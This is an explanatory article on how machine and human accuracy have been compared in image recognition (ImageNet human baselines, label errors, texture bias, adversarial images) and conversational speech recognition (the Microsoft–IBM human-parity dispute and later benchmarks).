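A colleague who practised on only 100 images did much worse, missing 12.0% of 258 images, while GoogLeNet missed 5.8% of them. Nearly half of the colleague's errors came from overlooking the right category.

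The two people often missed different images. Of the 204 images that both labelled, Karpathy missed 11, the colleague missed 24, and both missed only 5. Russakovsky and colleagues therefore considered an "optimistic" labeller who is right whenever either person is. They estimated this labeller's error at 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The comparison favours people, because the pair has up to ten guesses between them and GoogLeNet has five. The 2.4% is also a rough estimate, because with five misses in 204 images the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

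### What Karpathy and GoogLeNet got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues sorted the errors on the 1,500 images by cause. The main groups were these:

| Cause | Karpathy (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Did not think of the category | 18 | – |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
| Too few example pictures | 4 | – |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
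| Colour or contrast filter on the photograph | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

About 60% of Karpathy's errors fall in the first two rows of the table, and came from not knowing dog breeds or which categories were on the list. GoogLeNet typically failed at things people find easy, such as noticing an ant on a stem or recognising a computer-drawn scorpion. People can also infer from a few feathers near a hand that the hand holds a quill. The two error rates were close but came from very different mistakes, and a good part of the human rate reflected unfamiliarity with the category names.

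### The 4.94% claim

Kaiming He and colleagues had to combine all six of their networks to get below Karpathy's error of 5.1%. Their best single network had an error of 5.71% on the validation images.

Karpathy's score also carries the luck of which 1,500 images came up. For an error rate p measured on n images, the standard error, which is the typical size of that luck, is √(p(1 − p)/n):

√(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) ≈ 0.0057

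The standard error of Karpathy's score is 0.57 percentage points, more than three times the 0.16-point gap between the two scores. A 95% range for his true error runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%. On 1,500 photographs, the gap is a difference of two or three images. To make it twice the standard error, Karpathy would have had to label about 75,000 images, which would take more than 1,200 hours at one a minute. The standard error also reflects only the choice of images. The choice of person made a far bigger difference, since the colleague's error rate was 12.0%.

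The title of the Microsoft paper includes the words "Surpassing Human-Level Performance", but Kaiming He and colleagues say in the text that their result does not mean machines see better than people in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects in cases trivial for a person. Their networks missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights, often where the right answer depended on understanding the scene. Microsoft was bolder in its publicity, announcing that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" on the ImageNet task.

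A network reached 4.94% error, below Karpathy's 5.1%, in February 2015, ten months before the same four researchers published ResNet. Some later accounts credit ResNet instead. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, dates the crossing by a ResNet score. *Vision*, a set of study notes on GitHub, calls the ResNet paper the first to bring machine error below the human level. These accounts have a better case if the question is which result beat Karpathy by more than luck could explain, because ResNet's 3.57% was 2.7 standard errors below 5.1%.

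AI Impacts also had five untrained people try the public version of Karpathy's web page. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. Set against the contest winners, the various human scores give very different dates for the crossing:

| Human score | Top-5 error | First contest winner below it |
|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people | 19% | AlexNet, 2012 (16.4%) |
| Colleague with 100 practice images | 12.0% | Clarifai, 2013 (11.7%) |
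| Karpathy with 500 practice images | 5.1% | ResNet, 2015 (3.57%) |
| Karpathy's guess for a team of dedicated experts | about 3% | Trimps-Soushen, 2016 (2.99%) |
| "Optimistic" pair | 2.4% | SENet, 2017 (2.25%) |

Several of these margins are too small to be meaningful. Still, the year networks reached "human-level" performance could be any from 2012 to 2017, depending on how hard the human tried. Karpathy wrote in February 2015 that "Human accuracy is not a point" and described it as a curve on which people make fewer errors with more effort.

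### Relabelled images and five trained people

Every score so far depends on the official labels being right. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that 0.3% of them were wrong, but they checked only images that Karpathy or GoogLeNet had missed, so they would have overlooked any wrong label that both included among their five guesses. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, searched the whole validation set with an algorithm, had online workers check the labels it flagged, and estimated that at least 6% were wrong. Lucas Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for the same images in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) and found that recent networks had improved much less on the new labels than on the old ones. Some of the apparent progress seems to have come from learning the quirks of the original labelling.

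Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, repeated the human comparison much more carefully. They gathered the top predictions of 72 networks on about 40,000 images, and three of the researchers judged every distinct prediction right or wrong. About 18% of the ImageNet images had more than one correct label. Under their measure, multi-label accuracy, a system's single guess for an image counts as correct if it matches any correct label.

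Of the older measures, top-1 accuracy understated a typical network's multi-label accuracy by 8.9 points, and top-5 accuracy overstated it by 7.4. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so under top-5 scoring a network that recognises a turtle can list all five and be certain to include the right one without telling them apart.

Five of the researchers then served as the human labellers. They practised on dogs, monkeys and insects, consulted a dog-show judge, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories, and could look at 100 example pictures per category. Each labelled 2,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in the same way. The objects columns exclude every image labelled as an animal or other organism.

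| Multi-label accuracy | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best network of 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Lowest-scoring person | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Highest-scoring person | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

All five people scored 3 to 9 points higher than the networks of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. By this measure those claims were premature. The people again had the most trouble with animals. There were ten images that all five got wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, and 27 that all 72 networks got wrong, mostly of objects such as a cup or a nail. Three of the five people had seen the test images during the relabelling, but the two who had not still did better than the best network.

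Networks passed the best of these people two years later. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed by hand the remaining mistakes of two much stronger networks. One, a vision transformer with three billion weights, appeared to make 676 mistakes on about 20,000 images. A panel of five reviewers threw out 298 of these because the network's answer was right or arguable, or the official label was faulty. In the case that gave the paper its title, the label was "dough" and the network answered "bagel". In another, the reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and looked up its taxis to confirm that a yellow car was one.

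On the 1,000 ImageNet images that Shankar's labellers had seen, the two networks scored 97.8% and 98.6%, and the best person scored 97.4%. On objects alone the person was still ahead, 99.0% to 98.8%, a difference of about one photograph. Both networks were transformers that had first trained on billions of images, so their overall lead owed a good deal to data and designs that the 2015 systems did not have. The panel confirmed 378 mistakes by the three-billion-weight network and rated about 40% of them "major", meaning that anyone who understood the categories would see the answer was wrong, as when the network labelled a picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

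### The newly collected test set

In 2019, Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar built ImageNetV2 to find out whether years of tuning had fitted the networks to one particular test set. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, collecting 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period and asking online workers the same kind of question. Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for every network. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, however, which is poor evidence for over-tuning, since that should have hurt the most heavily tuned networks most.

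Much of the drop came from how the images were picked. Recht and colleagues measured how often workers agreed that a photograph showed its category, and chose new photographs to match the old ones on that score. When they picked only the photographs that workers agreed on most, accuracy was slightly above the original. Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that this matching was biased. The scores were noisy because only about ten workers rated each image, and the new candidates were worse on average, so their high scores were more often due to luck. Correcting for this reduced an 11.7-point drop to 3.6 points.

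Harder pictures are unlikely to explain the networks' entire loss of accuracy. The accuracy of the people in Shankar's study changed by less than one point between the two sets, while the networks lost 5 to 8 points on the same multi-label measure. The networks therefore had a small but real weakness to changes in the photographs that barely affected trained people's accuracy.

Accuracy fell further when the photographs differed more from ImageNet's. In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, for which they asked people to photograph household objects at odd angles and in rooms where they don't usually belong. Networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. Two years later OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 72.3% on ObjectNet. A residual network with the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%, scored 32.6%.

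Data on that scale may help more by making the test images familiar than by making networks better at handling unfamiliar ones, because the internet already contains photographs, sketches and cartoons of nearly everything. In work published in 2025, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this by training CLIP-style networks only on natural photographs, and found that much of the robustness to drawings and other renditions disappeared. Meta's DINOv3, also from 2025, still dropped from 88.4% on ImageNet to 81.4% on ImageNetV2.

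Current chatbots that accept images show a related fault. In 2025 An Vo and colleagues gave leading models pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes, and asked them to count. The models counted correctly about 17% of the time and mostly gave the number from the familiar version.

### Texture and shape

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested which features of a photograph the networks were using. They used a neural network technique that repaints one image in the texture of another to make pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of a different one, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories, and the people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9%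 of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%.

The networks could use shape, but ImageNet hardly required it. In 2019 Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge presented a network that processed patches of 33 × 33 pixels one at a time and added up the evidence for each category, ignoring how the patches fitted together. Its top-5 error was 12.4%, close to that of Karpathy's colleague. Unlike the colleague, it would have done nearly as well on scrambled photographs.

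Training can reduce the bias toward texture. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in random painting styles, so that texture no longer predicted the category, a ResNet-50 trained on the new images chose the shape 81% of the time. Scale also helped. In 2023 a Google vision transformer with 22 billion weights reached 87% with no special training for shape. Chatbots that combine a vision network with a language model have been less consistent. In work published in 2025, Paul Gavrikov and colleagues could move one chatbot's share of shape choices from 49% to 72% just by rewording the request.

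Tom Burgert and colleagues rejected the original diagnosis in 2025. They argued that forcing a network to choose between two cues shows which one wins but reveals little about how much the network depends on either. They removed shape, texture or colour one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. The convolutional networks relied mostly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts, and modern designs and training reduced that dependence. This fits rather well with Brendel and Bethge's work on patches. The older networks used small details, whatever one calls them, and made little use of the whole figure.

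### Adversarial images

An attacker can leave a trained network's weights alone and adjust the pixels of an image to raise the loss. Christian Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013, and AlexNet labelled a whole series of visibly ordinary photographs "ostrich". Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy gave a one-step recipe the next year:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the image and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each pixel value, so every value moves up or down by the same small amount ε. With ε at 0.007, about one step on a 256-step brightness scale, GoogLeNet's classification of a panda photograph changed from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%.

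Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks can tolerate random noise and still fail on a faint, carefully chosen pattern because they have so many inputs. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 colour values. If one unit takes all of them as inputs and every weight has a size of 0.01, moving each input by 0.007 in the direction that raises the unit's total will raise it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the total by 0.03.

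Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that such patterns are useful for classification. They slightly altered small training pictures so that a network put each one in a randomly chosen category, then labelled each picture with that category. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained on these pictures still scored 63.3% on ordinary test pictures, where guessing gives 10%. Networks evidently learn patterns that people do not see, and these help on normal photographs but stop helping when somebody tampers with the pictures.

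Defences have improved slowly. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published ones and broke six completely and a seventh partly. Adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images, has held up best. On ImageNet, with each pixel value changed by at most 4 steps out of 255, one of the strongest such networks classified about 79% of ordinary images and 60% of attacked ones correctly, and a 2024 refinement raised the figure for attacked images to 62%. Giving a model more computation when it answers may also help. In January 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that the company's o1 models resisted many kinds of attack better when given longer to reason, though with exceptions.

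### Replies in defence of the comparison

Defenders of the 2015 comparison can point out that the human had easier conditions. Karpathy had example pictures, a search box and unlimited time, while a network had to answer from the pixels alone. Russakovsky and colleagues predicted in 2014 that people would soon beat the best networks only with "significant effort, expertise, and time". This proved true of Shankar's labellers, who trained for weeks and then spent about 36 hours each on the final 2,000 images. For most practical purposes, the relevant human is closer to AI Impacts' untrained volunteers, whom AlexNet had already outperformed.

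The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that the networks' odd failures do not prove they lack human abilities, because a difference in behaviour may come from a difference in conditions. People have blurry peripheral vision, for example, and may not see a pattern that a network receives in full. Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou had earlier shown people images that look like static or abstract patterns but that networks confidently label as objects. Asked to choose between the network's label and a random one, most people picked the network's label more often than chance.

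Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that images built to fool networks also misled people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of a photograph, with pixel values altered by as little as 2 steps in 255, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. This effect is tiny compared with the effect on networks, one of which classified an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

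The best evidence for the defenders came from Geirhos's own group in 2021. On most of 17 sets of distorted or restyled images, the largest networks of the time matched or beat people who saw each picture briefly. But the networks tended to fail on the same images as one another and on different images from people, which is evidence against the idea that equal scores mean equal ways of seeing.

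## Speech recognition and the disputed claim of human parity

In October 2016, twenty months after Microsoft's image researchers reported a 4.94% error rate on ImageNet, the company's speech researchers said they had matched people at transcribing telephone calls. Their system got 5.8% of the words wrong on a standard test, and professional transcribers got 5.9% wrong. Five months later IBM published its own measurement of human error, 5.1%, and rejected the claim. As with Karpathy's score, the human error rate depended heavily on who did the work and how long they spent on it. Microsoft's system also only partly resembled the ImageNet winners, because it combined convolutional networks with recurrent ones and with older components that contained no neural network.

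### From sound to transcript

Many different word sequences could lie behind a recording A. Recognisers of the period looked for the sequence W with the largest value of

P(A | W) × P(W)

The acoustic model estimates the first factor, the probability that someone saying W would produce those sounds, and the language model estimates the second, the probability that anyone would say W at all.

The system in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) first turns sound into something like a picture. It cuts each recording into 25-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy in 40 frequency bands within each window. One second of speech becomes a grid with 100 columns and 40 rows, in which vowels appear as horizontal stripes and an "s" as a cloud near the top.

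The acoustic model then estimates which speech sound each column belongs to. English has about 40 speech sounds, but each one changes with its neighbours (the "t" in "tree" is closer to "ch" than the "t" in "ten" is). Recognisers therefore treat each combination of a sound and its two neighbours as a separate unit, and divide each unit into a beginning, a middle and an end. That makes 40 × 40 × 40 × 3 = 192,000 categories, far too many to have good examples of each, so designers merge the ones that sound alike. Most of Microsoft's networks had 9,000 categories after merging, which makes the task much like ImageNet's, with its 1,000 categories. Two of Microsoft's convolutional networks took in 41 columns at a time, about 0.4 seconds of speech.

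People vary how long they hold each sound, so the system must also let a sound last for different numbers of columns. A hidden Markov model does this. It represents the word "set" as a chain of nine stages, three each for "s", "e" and "t", and at every column it assigns probabilities to staying in the current stage and moving to the next. A pronunciation dictionary lists the sounds in each word.

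The network's output must be corrected before the hidden Markov model can use it. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that the network estimates the probability of a category given the sound, while the model needs the probability of the sound given the category. Dividing each output by its category's share of the training data converts one into the other, up to a constant. For example, if the network gives 0.30 to a category that made up 10% of the training data and 0.06 to one that made up 1%, the corrected scores are 3 and 6, so the sound fits the rarer category better.

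The simplest language models estimate how probable a word is from the few words before it, using counts from a large body of text. Suppose the sound in the middle of "bread _ butter" fits "in" twice as well as "and", but "bread and butter" is a thousand times more common than "bread in butter". Multiplying the sound and language scores still favours "and" by 500 to 1.

The last part is the search. With a vocabulary of about 30,500 words there are roughly 10⁴⁵ possible ten-word sentences, and no program can score them all. The decoder works through the recording from left to right, keeping only the partial transcripts that are scoring well, and the Microsoft system ended up with a list of the 500 best. Slower and better language models then rescored that list. Xiong and colleagues checked how much this shortcut limited accuracy. For one of their networks, always choosing the best of the 500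 would have given an error rate of 2.7%, less than half the full system's. The search usually found a good transcript, and the difficulty was in identifying it among the 500.

### Feed-forward networks from 2009 to 2012

Until about 2010 the standard acoustic model was a Gaussian mixture, which describes the typical measurements for each category of sound as a sum of bell curves. Researchers had tried neural networks since the 1980s. In Microsoft Research's *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*, Dong Yu, a speech researcher at the company, says that the mixtures outperformed neural networks on large vocabularies once people found better ways to train the mixtures.

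Hinton and colleagues, writing for groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, describe how deep neural networks came to outperform Gaussian mixture models. These networks were feed-forward stacks of fully connected layers, with no convolution or memory. In 2009 they began to beat mixtures on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences used to test new ideas. Researchers then applied the method to Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. On one set of calls, Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the word error rate by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%.

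The Hinton review also breaks down results for a second set of calls, the Switchboard part of a test that the US standards institute NIST ran in 2000. Microsoft and IBM later argued over this set. Every system in the table trained on the same 309 hours of speech.

| Acoustic model | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 23.6% |
| Neural network, 1 hidden layer | 26.0% |
| The same, with five extra columns of sound on each side | 22.4% |
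| 7 hidden layers | 17.1% |
| The same, with more accurate training labels | 16.4% |
| The same, with the smallest weights removed | 16.1% |

A shallow network was worse than the old method until it received more of the surrounding sound, and then it was only slightly better. Adding layers made the biggest difference.

The gains varied considerably between tasks. On broadcast news the error rate fell only from 18.8% to 17.5%, and on YouTube videos from 52.3% to 47.6%. The researchers at first thought they had to train the layers one by one on unlabelled sound before using any labels. By 2012 they had concluded that this helped mainly when labelled data were scarce, and that carefully chosen random starting weights gave much of the same benefit. Others later found the same with deep image networks.

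Some groups were already experimenting with convolution. One group slid its filters along frequency rather than time, because the same vowel sits a little higher or lower in different people's voices. The hidden Markov model coped with much of the variation in timing. The group shared weights only between nearby frequencies, because a burst of energy at a low pitch and one at a high pitch are different sounds.

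### Recurrent and convolutional networks in the 2016 system

A feed-forward network receives a fixed stretch of sound, and anything outside that window is lost to it. An LSTM keeps its memory in a cell c. At each column of sound it updates the cell and produces an output h:

c = f · c′ + i · g

h = o · tanh(c)

Here c′ is the cell's previous value and g is the new information. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current column and its own previous output. If the old value is 0.8, the new information is −0.5, f is 0.9 and i is 0.1, the cell becomes 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67, close to its old value. With f near 1 and i near 0, a cell can hold a value over dozens of columns. Because the cell adds new information to what it keeps of the old value, gradients can flow back through many steps without fading, much as they do through a residual connection.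 Microsoft used pairs of LSTMs, one reading forwards and one backwards, because the sound after a given moment is as informative as the sound before it.

The researchers also trained three kinds of convolutional network. One followed VGG and another followed ResNet, and both slid small filters over time and frequency together, treating the grid as an image. The third, LACE, had layers that took in progressively wider stretches of time and learned weights for which parts of each stretch mattered most. It also had residual connections. Xiong and colleagues compared early versions of these networks on the Switchboard test:

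| Word error rate on Switchboard | Baseline | With speaker description | With sequence training too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 13.4% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Residual convolutional | 11.1% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 10.3% | 9.9% | 8.9% |
| LACE | 10.4% | 9.3% | 8.5% |

The speaker description is a list of 100 numbers that summarises the speaker's voice. Sequence training changes what the network tries to maximise. Instead of getting each column right, it raises the score of the correct sentence relative to every competing sentence:

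log [ P(W) P(A | W) / Σ P(W′) P(A | W′) ]

where the sum runs over all possible sentences W′. With both additions the plain feed-forward network reached 10.2%, about where the LSTM had started, so the training method was worth roughly as much as the choice of network. The convolutional networks gained more from the additions than the LSTM did and finished slightly ahead of it.

Recurrent networks were also used in the language model. They can carry information from the whole sentence, while models based on word counts use only the last three words or so. For the residual network, recurrent language models reduced the error rate from 8.6% to 6.9%, and adding LSTM versions brought it to 6.6%. The same network had an error rate of 7.7% when trained on 300 hours of speech instead of 2,000.

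The final system merged the transcripts of several acoustic models by a weighted vote on each word. These figures all include the LSTM language models:

| Acoustic model | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Residual convolutional network | 6.6% | 12.5% |
| VGG and residual networks fused | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| Best single LSTM | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| Four LSTMs combined | 6.0% | 11.6% |
| Full system | 5.8% | 11.0% |

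CallHome, the other half of the NIST test, consists of calls between friends and relatives, which are more casual and have no set topic. The best single acoustic model was convolutional, but four LSTMs combined did better. Adding convolutional networks to those four lowered the error rate by another 0.2 points on Switchboard and 0.6 on CallHome. The result is therefore hard to credit to convolution, or to any one kind of network.

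### The margin over the transcribers

Machines had already done better than some people on easier speech. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports that the developers of Deep Speech 2 compared the system in 2015 with transcribers hired online. On audiobooks, its error rate was 5.33% and the transcribers' was 5.83%. Conversation is harder, and nobody had a reliable human error rate for it. People in the field commonly quoted 4%, which Xiong and colleagues traced to a "personal communication" with no data behind it.

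To get a better estimate of human error, Microsoft's researchers used the commercial firm that transcribed dozens of hours of speech for the company every week. One person typed each recording, and a second listened through and corrected it. One week the researchers added the NIST recordings to the firm's regular work without pointing them out. Like the machine, the transcribers heard short fragments from one side of the call. Their error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome.

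The Switchboard test has about 21,400 words, so the 0.1-point gap there is about 21 words, or roughly 1,240 errors against 1,260. On CallHome the 0.3-point gap is about 65 words. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) reports that the usual significance tests found no significant difference between machine and human, which is enough for parity.

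One kind of mistake accounted for more errors than the whole margin between the machine and the human transcribers on Switchboard. The machine transcribed a hesitation such as "uh" as an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" 29 times, while the transcribers did so four times. Speakers use "uh" to ask the other person to wait and "uh-huh" to encourage them to go on, so anyone following the conversation has good reason to distinguish them. The researchers suspected that hasty labelling of the training data was partly responsible.

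### IBM's objection

IBM's researchers thought the 5.9% human error rate was suspiciously high. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues had the transcription company Appen assign three transcribers to work separately on the same test. Appen chose them for their past work and taught them the conventions used in the official transcripts. They spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech, and a fourth, senior transcriber then checked their transcripts.

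| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's transcriber 1, checked | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 2, checked | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3, checked | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On Switchboard the differences between human and machine are small, and before checking, transcriber 1's error rate of 6.1% was worse than that of Microsoft's system. On CallHome, even the worst unchecked transcript had an error rate of 8.7%, well below that of either machine. Much of the gap between Microsoft's and IBM's measurements of human error came from missing words. On CallHome, Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber left them out 20 and 18 times.

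IBM's system, like Microsoft's, combined different kinds of network. With a simple language model, its best LSTM had a word error rate of 7.2% on Switchboard and its residual network 7.6%. Combining these two with another LSTM lowered the rate to 6.7%, and better language models lowered it to 5.5%. IBM held the record but said its system still fell short of people, which is unusual in this field and makes the objection easier to believe.

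Saon and colleagues also criticized the test itself. Of the 40 people on the Switchboard test recordings, 36 also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. A network can learn how particular people speak, so the test may have made every system look better than it was. IBM's average error rate over six test sets was about 8%, which the researchers thought more realistic.

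### Microsoft's replies

Stolcke and Droppo responded to IBM's suspicion about familiar voices by separating out the four speakers who were not in the training data. The machine's average error was 5.9% for the familiar speakers and 7.5% for the four new ones. The human transcribers, who had no training on any of these people, showed the same pattern, with 6.0% and 7.7%, so the new speakers were apparently just harder to understand. This explanation is probably right, though four speakers is a very small sample.

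The Microsoft researchers also argued that the human error rate has no natural minimum. IBM had picked the best of three transcribers after seeing their test scores, and could have reported an even lower rate by hiring more people or letting them confer. IBM's transcribers could also hear whole conversations, which helps with names and unfamiliar ways of speaking, while Microsoft's heard isolated fragments. The Microsoft researchers conceded that this deprived people of an advantage the machine did not yet have, but said they wanted to measure ordinary professional work.

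The rest of the reply compared the kinds of errors that the machine and the transcribers made. Speakers who were hard for the machine also tended to be hard for the transcribers, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. Apart from the "uh-huh" problem, both mostly made errors on the same short words, such as "I", "it" and "and". At a speech conference in 2017, the researchers showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts, one human and one machine, next to the correct text, and asked which was which. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 attempts, or 53%, which is not clearly better than guessing. The display had no sound, and the test could show only that the mistakes look alike on paper. It did not measure how many mistakes a careful person would make.

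In August 2017 Microsoft reported a new system with a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, equal to that of the best human transcriber in IBM's tests. The system added an acoustic model that combined convolutional and LSTM layers in one network, and language models that used the earlier part of the conversation. The result removed most of IBM's case against human parity on Switchboard, but not on CallHome, where IBM had reported error rates of 6.8% for humans and 10.3% for the best machine.

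The claim had become more modest by then. The 2016 paper by Xiong, Droppo and colleagues was retitled *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* for its journal version, and the abstract describes the human error rate as that of "commercial bulk transcription". The claim was true in that sense, but the earlier title had promised more. On calls from a 2003 test, careful transcribers disagreed with each other on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. IBM's system made about 8% errors on that test, which suggests it was more accurate than quick transcribers but much less accurate than careful ones.

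### Network types in 2025 and 2026

Most speech recognisers now use a single network, trained on years' worth of transcribed recordings, to turn sound into words, instead of separate acoustic, pronunciation and language models. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a running comparison that covered 86 systems by March 2026. Its most accurate systems combine an encoder, which turns the sound into lists of numbers, with a decoder, which writes the text one piece at a time.

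The leading encoders are Conformers, a Google design from 2020. Each Conformer block has a transformer layer, which covers the whole recording, and a convolutional layer, which captures detail over neighbouring moments. Convolution therefore remains one component of the best recognisers. The leading decoders are transformers, and several are language models that were trained on text before they were connected to sound. Recurrent networks have declined far more than convolution. One family of decoders, the recurrent neural network transducer, is named after them, and recognisers of that family are popular because they are fast, but the best of them came tenth.

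The top system, from the Canadian company Cohere, averaged 5.42% errors over eight sets of short English recordings, ranging from audiobooks to business meetings. The best average on longer recordings was 7.32%. Error rates vary widely around these averages. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) puts the best current system at about 2% for read speech and 5% to 12% for spontaneous speech, compared with 20% to 30% for the best systems of 2005.

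### Noise, accents and overlapping voices

How speech recognisers compare with people now depends on the recording. OpenAI's 2022 paper *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* compared the company's recogniser, Whisper, with professional transcription services on 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings. Transcribers working without computer help had an error rate only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. The most accurate transcripts came from a service whose transcribers had computer help.

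People were still clearly better than machines at transcribing American talk radio. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports that a machine's transcripts differed from a person's on 5.14% of words, while two people transcribing the same clips differed on 2.57%.

In steady noise the best machines have passed ordinary listeners. de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, asked 20 people to transcribe read sentences, some of them buried in background noise. The participants could pause and replay as often as they liked. The figures are the share of words right, after deducting inserted words:

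| | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 listeners | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| QuartzNet (convolutional, 19 million weights) | 94.6% | 58.2% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| Parakeet (Conformer type, 600 million weights) | 97.0% | 95.0% |

QuartzNet, a purely convolutional recogniser of the older type, matched the listeners on clean speech but became far less accurate in noise. Parakeet and Whisper trained on enormous amounts of varied speech, and their decoders can infer an unclear word from its context. The listeners were volunteers, not professional transcribers, so this is a lower bar than IBM's. Whisper also sometimes repeats a phrase over and over, which no person would do. In the worst case, it inserted so much text that its errors came to more than twenty times the number of words spoken. The researchers counted such cases as zero accuracy to keep them from distorting the averages.

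*Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) compared how well people and machines wrote down car number plates, which give no context for guessing missed characters. The plates were read out over simulated emergency radio with bursts of data missing. People beat Google's recogniser in every condition. A recogniser based on Whisper beat people in one case, when the bursts were short and the radio used a particular compression method.

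Accents have long been a weakness of speech recognisers. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from five large companies on interviews with Americans and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Unfamiliar accents are also hard for people, so any comparison between humans and machines depends on who is listening. In *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks*, Kankanala, Chandra and Ganapathy (2025) played three-minute stories to 40 Indian listeners, half of them native speakers of Hindi and half of Kannada, and asked questions about the content. When a single voice read in Indian English, their second language, the listeners answered 81.3% of the questions correctly, while models from Google and OpenAI scored between 89% and 95%.

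Recognisers still struggle most when several people talk at once. In *The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (2026), a contest in transcribing conversations recorded through microphones on glasses, the average character error rate for two-person talk rose from 8.6% when voices hardly overlapped to 14.2% when they overlapped more than 15% of the time. An ordinary recogniser also cannot tell whose words the user wants. *Xiaomi-CocktailASR-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that takes a few seconds of the target person's voice as input before the mixed recording. Its training included examples in which that person never speaks and the correct output is empty.

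Kankanala and colleagues tested people on overlapping voices too. They mixed a man's story with a woman's at equal loudness and told listeners and models which of the two to follow. These are the scores on questions about the story they were meant to follow:

| | Indian English | Hindi | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 72.5% | 91.0% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 87.8% | 97.0% | 88.5% |
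| GPT-4o Audio (OpenAI) | 85.8% | 83.5% | 73.0% |

People beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro in their native languages, but most models beat them in English. The difference was larger on questions about the story listeners were meant to ignore. For the Hindi mixture, people answered 59% of these questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 82.5%. People had largely shut out the second voice, while the model had taken in most of what both speakers said.

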